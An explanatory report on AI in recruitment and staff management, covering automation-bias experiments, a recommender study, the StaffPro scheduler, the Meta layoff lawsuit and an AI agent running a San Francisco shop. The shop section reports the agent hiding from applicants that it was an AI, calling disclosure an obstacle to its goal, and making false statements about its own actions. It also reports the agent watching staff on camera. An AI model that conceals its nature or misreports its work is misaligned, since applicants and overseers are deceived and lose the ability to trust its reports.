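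Recruiters can't always choose how much to hand over to AI. Managers had told some to use it more, and several said they needed it to cope with applications that AI had helped to write. Junior recruiters worried about losing skills, or never acquiring them. One said that when she asks technical screening questions written by ChatGPT, she is just reading "from a prompter". Someone in that position can hardly tell whether the questions are good. Others had stopped trusting polished résumés and relied instead on "gut instinct" or a sense of cultural fit, which may bring back the prejudices they hoped AI would remove.

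### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. The experiment by Wilson and colleagues is only a loose example, because there was no evidence against the applicants whom the AI recommended. A clearer example is a 2020 experiment, cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

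A more accurate AI can make reviewers less careful, because they find errors less often. If one recommendation in five is wrong, a reviewer who checks 20 files will find about four errors. If one in a hundred is wrong, she will probably find none, and she may stop looking. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, modelled this argument formally and tested it on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés. The recruiters judged applicants' mathematical ability, and Dell'Acqua could compare their judgements with real scores because the data came from an international test of adult skills (Collins 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*).

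Accounts of the result differ. Collins quotes a popular book by Ethan Mollick, which says that recruiters with high-quality AI did worse than those with low-quality AI or none. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reports more narrowly that experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when they had the better AI. In either version, an employer can't assume that pairing a good recruiter with a good model will lead to better decisions.

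Reviewers also need time. Wilson and colleagues allowed about a minute for each qualified applicant, to match real screening. At that pace, reviewing the 300 applications for the hospital's payroll post would take about five hours. An employer that bought an agent to save that time has little reason to use it checking the agent's work.

Reviewers also cannot correct mistakes they never see, such as the rejection of a good payroll applicant among the 220 whom the agent did not advance. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing human oversight, uses AI-scored interviews as an example and identifies the main risk as a score that understates the applicant's suitability. If that score falls below the cutoff, the reviewer never opens the applicant's file.

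Explanations may help reviewers judge whether a score was given for a good reason. According to research cited by Wilson and colleagues, explanations can reduce people's over-reliance on AI, but this depends on the type of explanation and the difficulty of the task. LLMs can also write a fluent, confident justification for a poor recommendation. If the explanation points to a passage in the CV, the reviewer can at least check it against that passage.

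### When reviewers reject good advice

People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice when they would do better to follow it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, found it among 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Germany and Italy in 2023. The half who worked in personnel chose between two applicants twelve times, and were paid according to how many sums one of their chosen applicants had solved correctly in five minutes.

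Some participants decided alone. Others got advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told them which kind they had, and the screen showed how much each characteristic counted for or against an applicant, so they could see when an applicant gained points for being a man. They were still just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one.

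Participants didn't follow either AI much. Even when the AI graded one applicant far above the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, but on average those with an AI earned no more than those without. The advice may have been better than an employer could expect, because the models had learned from the same pool of applicants.

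Through this independence, the professionals lost most of the benefit of good advice, yet they still adopted some of the AI's bias. Participants without AI favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men.

A reviewer who often disagrees with the AI is not necessarily reviewing well. Suppose an AI is right about 90 of 100 files, and a reviewer overrules it on 20. If she corrects six of its ten errors but also reverses 14 correct recommendations, 82 files end up right, down from 90. An auditor who counted only how often she overruled the AI might think she was conscientious.

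Differences between the tasks could explain why people followed AI advice almost exactly in one experiment and ignored it in another. Wilson and colleagues used applicants of similar quality, so their participants had few reasons of their own to prefer anyone. In the other experiment, the applicants differed in education, age, income and interview score, and the professionals had to state which characteristics they valued before they saw any advice. People who have already committed to criteria may find it easier to disagree with a machine, whether or not they are right. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

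### Evidence that a combination can help

Some combinations of people and software seem to improve decisions. Evidence comes from the AI interviews at PSG and from Jobindex, a Danish job site whose system recommends candidates to recruiters.

Kaya, who works at Jobindex, and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. For each vacancy, the system listed 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could work through the list and then search the database themselves, or skip the list and only search. Kaya and Bogers compared how likely women and men in the database were to be contacted.

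| Who chose the candidates | Women's chance of contact relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI alone (its top candidates, if contacted automatically) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list and then searched | 0.85 |
| – candidates they took from the list | 0.79 |
| – candidates they found in their own searches | 0.88 |

Recruiters who used both sources contacted the most balanced group. They didn't seem to lose good candidates as a result, since vacancies with more balanced lists got, if anything, slightly more positive replies. But recruiters chose when to use the AI's list, so those vacancies may have differed from the others. The AI's top candidates were almost as unbalanced in the vacancies where recruiters used the list (0.71) as overall (0.70), which suggests that the mix of jobs explains little of the gap.

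It is less clear how the combination helps, because recruiters couldn't see names, photographs or gender in the search results. Kaya and Bogers think that seeing the AI's suggestions influenced the later searches. Part of the 0.88 could also arise because, if recruiters have already taken many suitable men from the list, a larger share of the suitable people left to find will be women. The figures also count contacts rather than hires, and Jobindex doesn't know whom the companies hired. A ratio below 1 doesn't prove discrimination, since it compares all women in the database with all men, whatever their occupations.

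The study supports letting reviewers look beyond the shortlist. Women's relative chances rose as recruiters gave candidates more attention, from 0.73 among those they only saw in the results to 0.85 among those they contacted. The balance varied from month to month, and Kaya and Bogers suggest workload as a plausible reason, because recruiters are told to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods.

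### What effective review would need

A reviewer needs the evidence behind a recommendation, access to the people the system rejected, enough time, and the authority to disagree. The employer needs a record of how often reviewers overrule the system and how often they are right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also calls for training that includes cases where the system is known to be wrong. It specifies that overruling the system must not harm a reviewer's career, as it could in a company that judges staff by how many files they process.

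| Condition | Has anyone tested it in these studies? |
|---|---|
| Access to the evidence | Partly. Wilson and colleagues gave everyone the full résumés, and people still followed the AI. |
| Access to rejected applicants | Partly. Recruiters at Jobindex who searched beyond the list contacted a more balanced group, but without random assignment. |
| Enough time | No. Nobody varied the time limit, and the evidence from busy months is indirect. |
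| Authority to disagree | No. Participants in both experiments could disagree freely, so nobody measured what happens when it has a cost. |
| A record of overruling | No. Professionals told Gaudeul and colleagues that they wanted guidance on when to overrule and feedback on the results. |
| Bias training | Partly. The implicit association test produced an inconclusive trend. |

The participants in *No Thoughts Just AI* followed the AI's recommendations even though they could read every résumé and choose any applicant. Being able to do both may be necessary for reviewers to correct the AI, but it is not enough when applicants are hard to tell apart.

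Surati and colleagues propose that recruiters explain their own reasoning before they see the AI's output. They base this on a 2021 finding by Buçinca and colleagues that making people think first can reduce over-reliance on AI. This would be easy to try in recruitment, but reviewers may become too attached to their first opinion and reject good advice, as many of the German and Italian professionals did.

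A reviewer can check rejected applicants by reading a random sample of their files instead of all of them. If six of the 220 rejected payroll applicants are well qualified, a reviewer who reads 20 files at random has a 44% chance of finding at least one of the six. With 50 files, the chance is 79%. An employer with many similar vacancies could read a few rejected files from each and would soon learn whether the agent regularly misses good people.

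Recording how well reviewers overrule the system is harder, because somebody has to know the right answer. An employer can plant test files with an obvious error, such as a required certificate that the system has overlooked, and count how many errors the reviewers catch. This works less well for fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that European discrimination law relies more on context and judges' intuition than on statistics. Without an agreed correct outcome, it is difficult to show that the system unduly influenced a reviewer.

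Employers can measure how much the AI's recommendation influences reviewers by hiding it on a random tenth of the files and comparing the reviewers' decisions on those files with their decisions on the rest. Suppose reviewers pass 40% of the applicants the AI recommends rejecting when they can't see the recommendation, and 5% when they can. Seeing the recommendation then leads them to reject most of the applicants they would otherwise have passed.

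## Rating, assigning and laying off existing staff

An employer knows an applicant from a CV, an interview and perhaps a test. It may have years of ratings, rotas, sick notes and messages for its own staff, and sometimes a log of what they do on their computers. More data should allow better judgements, but much of this data depends on the employer's earlier decisions, such as who got which work, so judgements based on it can repeat old mistakes as easily as correct them.

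### How StaffPro builds profiles and schedules

*StaffPro* (Maritan, 2025) describes an LLM agent that assigns tasks to workers while estimating their skills and preferences. It aims to find the schedule that best meets objectives a supervisor can write in plain language. Each completed task gives the agent more evidence for its estimates, and better estimates should lead to better schedules.

A profile rates each skill on seven levels, from "No competence" to "Expert", and each preference for a kind of task or a colleague on five levels. The ratings are based on four kinds of text: workers' descriptions of themselves, their reasons for accepting or refusing tasks, colleagues' comments, and reviews of finished work. The LLM extracts the observer, the worker, the skill and the suggested level from a sentence such as "Mara fixed the overtime errors without help". The agent stores these details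 with the date and a pointer to the original text, so that a person can check and correct them.

The agent then calculates a weighted average:

estimate = Σ(weight × level) / Σ(weight), where weight = γ^age × α

Here γ, which is at most 1, makes older observations count for less, and α is the weight supervisors give to the observer. Preferences have no α, because only the worker's own statements count. Suppose the levels run from 0 to 6 and γ is 0.9 per month. A manager with an α of 2 rates a worker at 5 this month, and a colleague with an α of 1 rated her at 2 ten months ago. The colleague's weight has shrunk to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the estimate is (2 × 5 + 0.35 × 2) / 2.35, or about 4.6, compared with 3.5 for a simple average.

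The agent schedules tasks in batches. Ordinary code finds the teams that have the right roles and enough free time, because an LLM might overlook these constraints. The LLM scores how well each worker's skills and preferences fit the task and adds a short justification. The system combines these scores with other objectives, such as low cost, short waiting times and an even workload, each weighted by its importance. It works through the tasks in order of priority and keeps the three best partial schedules at each step, so it can reject an assignment that suits one task but makes the next one harder to assign well.

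Workers can then accept or refuse their tasks, and supervisors make the final decision, so StaffPro prepares decisions but does not execute them. The agent also analyses the reasons for refusals and adds them to the worker's profile. This may spare workers tasks they dislike, but the system can also show supervisors how much refusals worsened the schedule, and workers who know that may refuse less often than they would like.

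### A test without real workers

Maritan ran the experiments on a consulting firm with 20 simulated employees in five professions and generated 3,000 tasks for teams of up to three people. Each employee had about 10 technical skills, 12 interpersonal skills, and preferences about 20 topics and their 19 colleagues. The agent's LLM was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. An LLM also wrote most of the feedback, while colleagues' comments came from templates.

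This feedback was unreliable by design. Observers' ratings contained random noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 levels. Except in performance reviews, they also contained a lasting bias of the same typical size towards a particular colleague's skill. Averaging 100 comments from one colleague would reduce the typical noise to 0.15 levels but leave the typical bias at 1.5.

The agent started with empty profiles. As feedback arrived, its skill estimates improved and it had to ask workers fewer questions. The observers' biases then stopped the errors in those estimates from shrinking further, and the errors fell sharply when Maritan removed the biases after 1,000 time steps. The quality of the assignments, measured against the best assignment possible at the time, also rose over the first 500 steps.

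This shows that the parts of the system work together, but it is weak evidence about real workplaces. Maritan calculated the quality of an assignment from the team's true skills, its compatibility and its mix of interpersonal skills, three of the nine objectives the agent was trying to maximise. A real project can fail for reasons that aren't in any profile. The simulated supervisors always accepted the first feasible schedule, and the experiments didn't compare the system with a human planner. The scheduler used in the tests also can't enforce deadlines.

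### How a wrong profile confirms itself

Even after thousands of tasks, the agent had not discovered some of the simulated workers' preferences, because it had never offered those workers a task that would reveal them. It can also remain wrong about a worker's skill if it never assigns a task that would test it.

Suppose Mara and Tom work in the hospital's payroll department. On the scale from 0 to 6, Mara's true skill at difficult pay runs is 5 and Tom's is 4. A colleague writes that Mara "is still fighting with the overtime module", meaning that the software is bad, but the agent records a 2 for her. The agent has Tom's level right. For simplicity, all observations count equally.

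The agent gives the difficult pay runs to Tom and routine entries to Mara, so the department's second-best person does its hardest work. Each month the manager writes that Mara handles standard entries reliably, and the agent records another 2 because the review contains no evidence of a higher skill. After six months, anyone who checks the profile will find seven consistent observations and a worker who does well at the tasks the agent chose for her.

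In the seventh month, Mara completes a difficult pay run while Tom is ill, and the manager's review suggests a 5. Her estimated rating rises only to (7 × 2 + 5) / 8, or about 2.4. If the same review had come right after the original mistake, the estimate would have been 3.5. When Tom comes back, he gets the next difficult run.

Discounting old evidence helps less than one might expect. If every observation loses 20% of its weight each month, Mara's estimate is still only about 2.7, because the six reviews that resulted from the original mistake are more recent and so count for more than the mistake itself. Meanwhile, Tom gets practice and Mara doesn't, so the profile may eventually become accurate.

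Maritan's simulation was poorly suited to finding this problem. Its performance reviews reflected workers' true skills, with some noise, regardless of which skills the task required, whereas a real manager sees only the skills a task uses. The simulation also randomly chose workers to assign to certain tasks or bar from them, which added variety that a real department may lack.

A supervisor can break the loop by giving Mara a difficult pay run and having Tom check it, though this takes some of Tom's time. StaffPro allows supervisors to force such an assignment. It would also help if the profile showed how many observations came from work hard enough to reveal the skill. After six months, Mara had seven observations, none of them from such work.

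### Why agreement with managers is not enough

An LLM can also rate finished work directly. *From Text to Insight* (2024) compared GPT-4's ratings of written work with those of human raters. The model's ratings were comparable to people's and more consistent. The average of several of its ratings correlated strongly with the average of several human ones. But the model was prone to the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the ratings of others. These results apply to written work that a model can read in full, and such work is only a small part of many jobs.

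Employers are likely to test such a system by comparing it with their managers, because they already have the managers' ratings. Suppose managers sort 100 employees into "good" and "poor" and are right about 70 of them. A model that agrees with the managers on 90 employees could be right about as many as 80, if it is right about the other ten, or as few as 60, if the managers are. The employer therefore can't tell from the 90% agreement whether the model is more or less accurate than the managers.

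Agreement between a model and a manager is even weaker evidence that a rating is accurate when both rely on the same information. A model that reads a manager's notes and reaches the manager's rating has summarised the manager's opinion, including any grudge. If managers and models both reward fluent writing, they will both overrate an employee who writes well but does poor work.

Objective output, such as the number of errors in a pay run, is a better standard where it exists, but it depends on the work each person is assigned. Tom may make more errors than Mara because his pay runs are harder. A fair test would give both of them the same faulty pay run to correct, then check whether the model's ratings predict the results better than the manager's. The test would still miss work that nobody counts, such as the help Mara gives to new colleagues.

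### Predicting who will leave

Predictions of who will resign are easier to check, because after a year the employer knows who has left. *Can Large Language Model Predict Employee Attrition?* (2024) found that a version of GPT-3.5 with extra training on the task predicted departures better than conventional statistical models. The paper used a well-known dataset of fictional employees that IBM created for practice. The result therefore shows that the model could find the patterns IBM put into the data, but it is little evidence of how well the model would predict real resignations.

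Even a good model gets many individual cases wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 employees will leave within a year, and a model flags 150 people, 75 of whom leave. It has found three quarters of the leavers, but half the people it flagged stay. A manager who treats all 150 as disloyal and gives their training places to others may drive some of them out, and then conclude that the model was right.

A manager also can't learn from a risk score what would make someone stay. For example, a model might give high scores to people who work a lot of overtime. The overtime may be wearing them out, or it may be a sign of an understaffed team with a bad manager, which a cap on hours wouldn't fix. The model can predict equally well in both cases, because it only needs overtime and resignations to occur together.

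The people most likely to leave may be the hardest to keep. Suppose one group of 100 employees has a 60% risk of leaving, mostly because they have already found other jobs, and an offer of better shifts lowers it to 58%. Another group of 100 has a 20% risk, and the same offer lowers it to 5%. The offer keeps two people in the first group and 15 in the second, but a manager who works down a list sorted by risk would make it to the first group. To find out whom an offer would keep, the employer has to make it to a random half of similar employees and compare how many in each half leave. It could also ask people what they want, though employees who are thinking of leaving may not say so.

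### What the plaintiffs allege against Meta

In April 2026, Meta announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its workforce. On 13 July, 26 current and former employees sued the company anonymously in a federal court in California. According to the law firm Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta’s Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions*, all of them had taken or sought legally protected leave in the two years before the cuts, or had asked for or received an accommodation for a disability.

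Plaintiffs in a lawsuit against Meta allege that the company used AI systems to score, rank and select the people it laid off. Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026) quotes the complaint's list, which includes the LLM assistant Metamate, "second-brain" agents that employees had trained, records of keystrokes and other activity, and performance rankings produced with the help of algorithms. The list also includes dashboards that showed how much each employee used AI by counting tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The dashboards allegedly sorted staff into categories such as "AI Native" and "AI Enabled".

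None of these measures refers to leave or disability, but the plaintiffs argue that the measures acted as proxies, reflecting both indirectly. They write in the complaint, quoted by Fortune (2026), that many of the scores "cannot be accumulated" by someone who is on protected leave or whose disability reduces their output. According to the law firm Holland & Hart, one plaintiff alleges that her AI-adoption score fell after her leave because the system counted her absence as a gap.

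An engineer who completes ten units of work a week reaches 260 over 26 weeks. A colleague who works just as fast but takes 12 weeks of parental leave during that period reaches 140, or 54% of the first engineer's total. Dividing each total by the weeks worked removes the difference. This doesn't help an employee whose disability lowers the weekly figure itself, or one whose token count takes a month to recover after a long absence. For them, the employer would have to ask whether the measure reflects anything the job requires, and measures of typing or chatbot use often may not.

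The plaintiffs say Meta did not adjust the scores for leave or pause the process to review such cases individually. They also allege that the company failed to test its systems for bias, according to The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers*.

### Meta's answer and the court's decisions

Meta denies that it used AI to choose whom to lay off. In a sworn declaration quoted in Black (2026), in *Wave of the Future*, a human resources director at the company, Linh Doan, stated that the decisions were "made by human business leaders based on documented, neutral criteria". Meta has also denied that it treated AI usage as a basis for layoffs or performance reviews, according to Wiessner, in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is...*

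If all of this answer is true, the central allegation fails, but its parts would prove less on their own. Human leaders can choose from a software-ranked list, and reviewers in experiments often followed such recommendations closely. Neutral criteria can still be unlawful if they have an unjustified disparate impact. So the case may depend more on what the criteria were and where the figures came from than on who made the final choice.

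The employees had agreed to settle disputes with Meta through arbitration, a private procedure outside the courts, so they asked the court only to stop the layoffs while their individual cases proceeded. Judge William Orrick refused an emergency order on 17 July. He found that they had raised "serious questions going to the merits", a lower threshold than showing that they would probably win, but had not shown irreparable harm. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* explains that he held that arbitration could make up for most of the losses, such as health insurance and unvested shares, with back pay or damages. He treated losing the right to live in the United States differently, and ordered Meta to explain why it had selected four plaintiffs who held visas through the company.

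On the use of AI, Orrick noted that the plaintiffs "were not in the rooms where it happened". They had no evidence to rebut Meta's account, so he had to accept it for the time being, Wiessner reports. Orrick did not find that the account was true. He wrote that exchanging evidence in arbitration would be "necessary to test the credibility of Meta's declarants", Black reports.

The employees then sought a longer-lasting injunction. At a hearing on 24 August, Orrick said they were unlikely to get one because the existing record did not persuade him that they would probably succeed. He considered arbitration the better place for their claims, including their request for an independent audit of the layoffs (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*). At that point, no court had decided whether Meta used AI to select people for dismissal.

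### What evidence could settle the dispute

The 26 plaintiffs' histories can't show that Meta singled out people who had taken leave. If one Meta employee in ten had taken protected leave, choosing 8,000 people to lay off at random would have included about 800 of them. An auditor would need to compare layoff rates for people who had and hadn't taken leave, among those with similar jobs and earlier ratings. If the rates differed, the auditor could remove the disputed scores from the ranking and see whose position changed. If no such ranking existed, that would support Meta.

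Only Meta has the data for this comparison. The plaintiffs' lawyers have publicly asked current and former employees for information about the selection. Arbitration may give the plaintiffs some of the records, but it is confidential and each plaintiff must proceed alone. Christine Webber, a workers' lawyer not involved in the case, told Wiessner that someone who proves in arbitration that a system discriminates can't share that evidence with colleagues. Companies generally respond that arbitration is faster and cheaper than a court case. The public may never learn how Meta chose the 8,000 people.

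### Managers who consult a chatbot

AI can also influence a dismissal when a manager asks a chatbot for advice, even if the company has no AI system for such decisions. *Your manager might be asking AI whether or not they should fire you* (Gilman, 2025) reports on a survey of 1,342 US managers, sponsored by the career website Resume Builder. About 60% said they relied on AI for decisions about the people who report to them. The percentages for particular decisions cover only those managers, so the table also converts them into approximate shares of all managers surveyed.

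| Decision | Share of managers who use AI for decisions about staff | Share of all managers surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Raises | 78% | 47% |
| Promotions | 77% | 46% |
| Layoffs | 66% | 40% |
| Dismissals | 64% | 38% |

These figures are probably a poor guide to how often AI changes a decision. A manager who has a chatbot polish a dismissal letter and one who asks it whom to dismiss might both say they use AI for dismissals. The survey also relies on managers' own accounts, and a career website benefits from alarming results. At the San Francisco shop, by contrast, the AI agent itself dismissed someone.

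Still, a chatbot usually has only the information the manager types in, a risk that a company's own system may avoid. If Mara's manager writes that she can handle only routine entries and asks whether to let her go, the chatbot will start from the same mistake as her profile, with no record of a pay run to correct it. About a third of the managers who used AI to manage people had received formal training in using it ethically, and about a quarter had received no training at all. Unless the company asks its managers or keeps their chats, it may not know that a chatbot had any part in the decision.

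## An AI agent that hired, managed and dismissed shop workers

In August 2026, Andon Labs, a small AI research company in San Francisco, announced that an AI agent running its shop had decided to dismiss an employee. The company published a detailed account of how this happened. As far as it knew, no AI had fired a person before.

Andon Labs tests AI agents by giving them real businesses to run. Its founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district and handed it to an agent named Luna, which opened it in April 2026 as Andon Market. Leib (2026), in *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, quotes Backlund as saying that the founders want to understand how models behave in situations they expect to become common.

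### The shop and its manager

Luna received a corporate card, internet access, a budget of $100,000 and an instruction to open a shop and make a profit. It chose the stock (mostly books, candles, prints, games and branded goods), set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna runs the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. Customers pick up a corded telephone and tell Luna what they want to buy.

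When the shop opened, SFist (2026) reported that the founders didn't expect it to make money. The rent is $7,500 a month, according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*. A year's rent therefore equals 90% of the original budget.

Luna is built on Claude, Anthropic's family of LLMs. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent that acts as chief executive, with sub-agents for purchasing, messages to customers and logistics. A similar system runs Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, where the agent is called Mona. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened the CVs, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers. The café has since passed a labour inspection.

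Legally, the shop's staff work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. Petersson said the company would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. Luna could buy a thousand of an item without approval, but its decisions about staff went through Andon Labs, which could block them.

### Whom Luna hired and what it told them

Luna posted job advertisements on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist within five minutes, according to the website Claw Times. It then interviewed applicants by phone for five to 15 minutes and offered some work after a single call. PSG's agent held calls of about the same length but left the judgement to recruiters, whereas Luna assessed the applicants and made the offers itself.

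Luna turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. Such experience is a reasonable requirement for a shop, and a model can easily check for it on a CV. Fortune reported two full-time employees in June. By the time of the dismissal, Luna had hired three people, at least one of them part-time, according to Pirate Wires (2026).

The magazine Success reports that Luna paid its female employees $2 an hour less than the man it hired, or about $4,000 a year less for someone who works 40 hours a week. Luna had too few employees for this to show that the model favours men, and in most of the experiments with invented applicants, newer models showed no gap or favoured women. The man may have had more experience or asked for more money. But a human employer would have to be able to explain the difference, and whoever is responsible for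 Luna should be able to as well.

Luna also didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI. It said that being run by an AI is "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", since it "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". The Next Web reports that Luna disclosed what it was when an applicant asked directly, while Claw Times reports that it hired two people without telling them. Both reports can be true if those two people never asked.

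Luna's prediction was plausible, since the prospect of AI matching had put off some jobseekers in an earlier field experiment. But an applicant is choosing a boss as well as a job, so if the information would change her decision, that is a reason to give it. PSG's agent could at least soften the disclosure by promising that a human would decide, which Luna could not have done.

Luna withheld the information without being told to, treating disclosure as a possible obstacle to its goal of staffing the shop. An employer that wants its recruiting agent to identify itself can make this a fixed opening line, as PSG did, rather than leave the choice to the model.

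### How Luna managed the shop

Luna failed to schedule staff for the opening, according to SFist. The Next Web places the mistake a day later, when Luna lost the rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff toilet and put 999 of them on sale. It picked a painter in Afghanistan for the shopfront, apparently because it had mishandled a location menu on the review site Yelp.

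These mistakes are funny and did the staff little harm, but others affected what employees could do at work. In June, two visitors from a Boston hospital's division of digital psychiatry tried to buy something while Luna was offline, but nobody had authorised the employee on duty to accept cash or cards. The visitors exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks before they got two mugs, which arrived broken.

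Luna also made false statements about its own actions, according to *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of press reports about AI. "Lies" may be too strong a word for some of them, because an LLM can produce a confident sentence about something it has no record of, and the sentence reads the same whether or not it is true. This is a nuisance in a conversation with a customer, but an employee has to be able to rely on a manager who says that cover for a shift has been arranged.

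Luna also watched the staff. Success reports that when Luna saw an employee on a security camera checking a phone during a quiet hour, it changed the employee handbook. A human boss rarely has time to watch a camera all day, but an agent can examine every image, and the staff can't tell from its behaviour when it is looking.

In other respects, Luna was lenient. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarises The Decoder's report on Andon Labs' August posts, Luna and Mona approved all 26 requests for time off across both shops and let 27 unexcused late arrivals pass without a warning. Luna also approved a seven-day working week, which may have broken California's labour rules and could have caused legal trouble for Andon Labs.

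### The dismissal, step by step

Luna wrote the employee handbook six days before the hiring, then lost track of it. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal.

One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. On one of those shifts the employee was working alone, and the shop opened 68 minutes late. Luna recorded six of the late arrivals and took no action on the other 11. According to TechFeed, the employee had also bought personal snacks with the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

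After several weeks, Andon Labs' staff intervened. They told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit", according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Luna found the rule and recommended a warning. The staff then pointed out that there had already been several formal conversations and a written warning to the employee.

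Luna then reviewed the whole record, listed the lateness, misuse of the card, ignored instructions and general unreliability, and recommended dismissal. As an alternative, it suggested a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and chose dismissal. Luna had advised giving the news in a conversation, so a person delivered it.

Luna recommended this dismissal, and humans decided on it and executed it. Corbeels (2026) criticises the headlines on this point in *AI-Informed Dismissal*. Andon Labs wrote that the case was "admittedly one where we had to remind her to act".

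The staff did more than remind Luna. They chose when to raise the issue and which employee to ask about, and they supplied the fact that changed Luna's recommendation. Their question was also leading, because people seldom ask whether someone is "really the right fit" unless they doubt it. Models tend to agree with the person talking to them. Andon Labs could test how much the wording mattered by replaying the case with a neutral request to review everyone's attendance, or by asking whether this employee deserved another chance.

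Luna also seems to have done more than agree. Its first answer was milder than the question invited. Its final list included misconduct unrelated to lateness, and the facts on it were apparently correct. A personnel officer who prepared such a list for a manager would have contributed a great deal to the decision without making it.

### Conflicting reports about the warnings and the model

Press accounts disagree on whether Luna had warned the employee. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Manager Wrote the Rule*, writes that Luna gave no warning about the late arrivals. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, reports repeated warnings, and The Next Web adds that Luna arranged extra training over several months.

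The order of events supports the account that includes warnings. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* also reports that Luna changed its recommendation only after a member of staff told it about earlier warnings, so they must have been on record unless the staff misinformed Luna. No prompt written warning followed the third late arrival, although the handbook required one.

The other version may come from the count of 27 late arrivals without a warning. A warning about the company card, or a talk about reliability in general, wouldn't contradict that count. It is still unclear how many warnings the employee received and how many came from Luna. Luna first recommended a warning rather than dismissal. TechFeed describes that warning as purely verbal, while Scottish Legal News calls it formal.

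The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model behind Luna, while The Star and TechFeed name Claude Opus 4.8. Reports from April also named Sonnet 4.6, but The Star quotes Andon Labs' August post directly. Andon Labs had evidently switched to Opus 4.8 by the time of the dismissal, and The Next Web probably repeated the older information.

One model therefore probably wrote the attendance rule and another applied it. "Luna" is the name of a role, with its files, tools and correspondence, and Andon Labs can replace the model that fills it. An employee who thinks she has an understanding with her manager may later be managed by a different model working from the same notes.

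### How an agent loses its own rule

An LLM's weights don't change during use, so the model can use information about earlier events only if the software includes that information in the next call. The contents of a call are known as the model's context. Four months of emails, orders, phone calls and camera images are far too much to include every time, so the software saves notes and documents elsewhere and puts a small selection into each call.

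Andon Labs wrote that the handbook "disappeared" from Luna's memory, but Luna found it when the staff asked, so the text still existed and the failure was in retrieving it. Suppose an employee writes that her bus is late and she will be there in ten minutes. The next call to the model contains her message, some recent correspondence and Luna's general instructions. If none of it mentions a handbook, nothing in particular prompts the model to search for one, and it writes a friendly reply. The same can happen at the next late arrival, so the rule can go unused indefinitely.

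Even if Luna had remembered the rule, it might never have issued a warning, because its records were incomplete. If the late arrivals were spread evenly over four months, the true number would be about four in any 30 days, which is above the limit of three. The six that Luna recorded would average between one and two, which is below it.

Luna also failed to act on its own initiative. The software calls a model when something happens, such as a message arriving, a tool returning a result or a timer going off, but nothing triggers a call when someone has been late too often. A human manager notices this without being prompted, but an agent that nobody has told to review attendance may never consider it. This could explain why Luna reacted so quickly to the employee with the phone, since that problem was visible in a single image, whereas the lateness was visible only across many shifts.

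Andon Labs regards both weaknesses as typical of current agents, which it says follow direct instructions well but are worse at retaining knowledge and taking initiative. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) had already described agents in the company's vending machines struggling with long-term planning.

Leaving the counting to ordinary code, as StaffPro does with working hours and roles, is a simple remedy for much of this. After each shift, a program could compare the employee's arrival time with the rota and count the late arrivals in the past 30 days. When the count reached three, it would send Luna the rule and the full record. The employee was on time for only six shifts, so the third late arrival came on the ninth shift at the latest. If the first three late arrivals were unexcused and fell within 30 days, the warning was due then, with at least 14 shifts left.

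An early warning might have saved the worker's job, because someone whose boss replies kindly to every late arrival can reasonably conclude that punctuality doesn't matter much. But a program that counts every minute would be stricter than most human managers, and somebody would still have to decide which late arrivals to excuse.

### The same case before seven models

Andon Labs gave the dismissal case to seven models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time, and GPT-5.6 Terra never did. Andon Labs also tested the older GPT-4o after a user on X predicted that it wouldn't fire anyone. It recommended dismissal in 20% of runs.

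The company concluded that the most advanced models would make the same decision as Luna and that weaker ones would hesitate more. The results suggest this, but three runs per model are very few. A model that recommends dismissal 70% of the time would do so in all three runs about a third of the time. A model with GPT-4o's rate of 20% would recommend no dismissals in three runs about half the time, so the results don't show whether GPT-5.6 Terra differs from GPT-4o. But the models as a group clearly weren't choosing at random. If each had an even chance of recommending dismissal in each run, four or more of the seven would have recommended it in all three runs less than 1% of the time.

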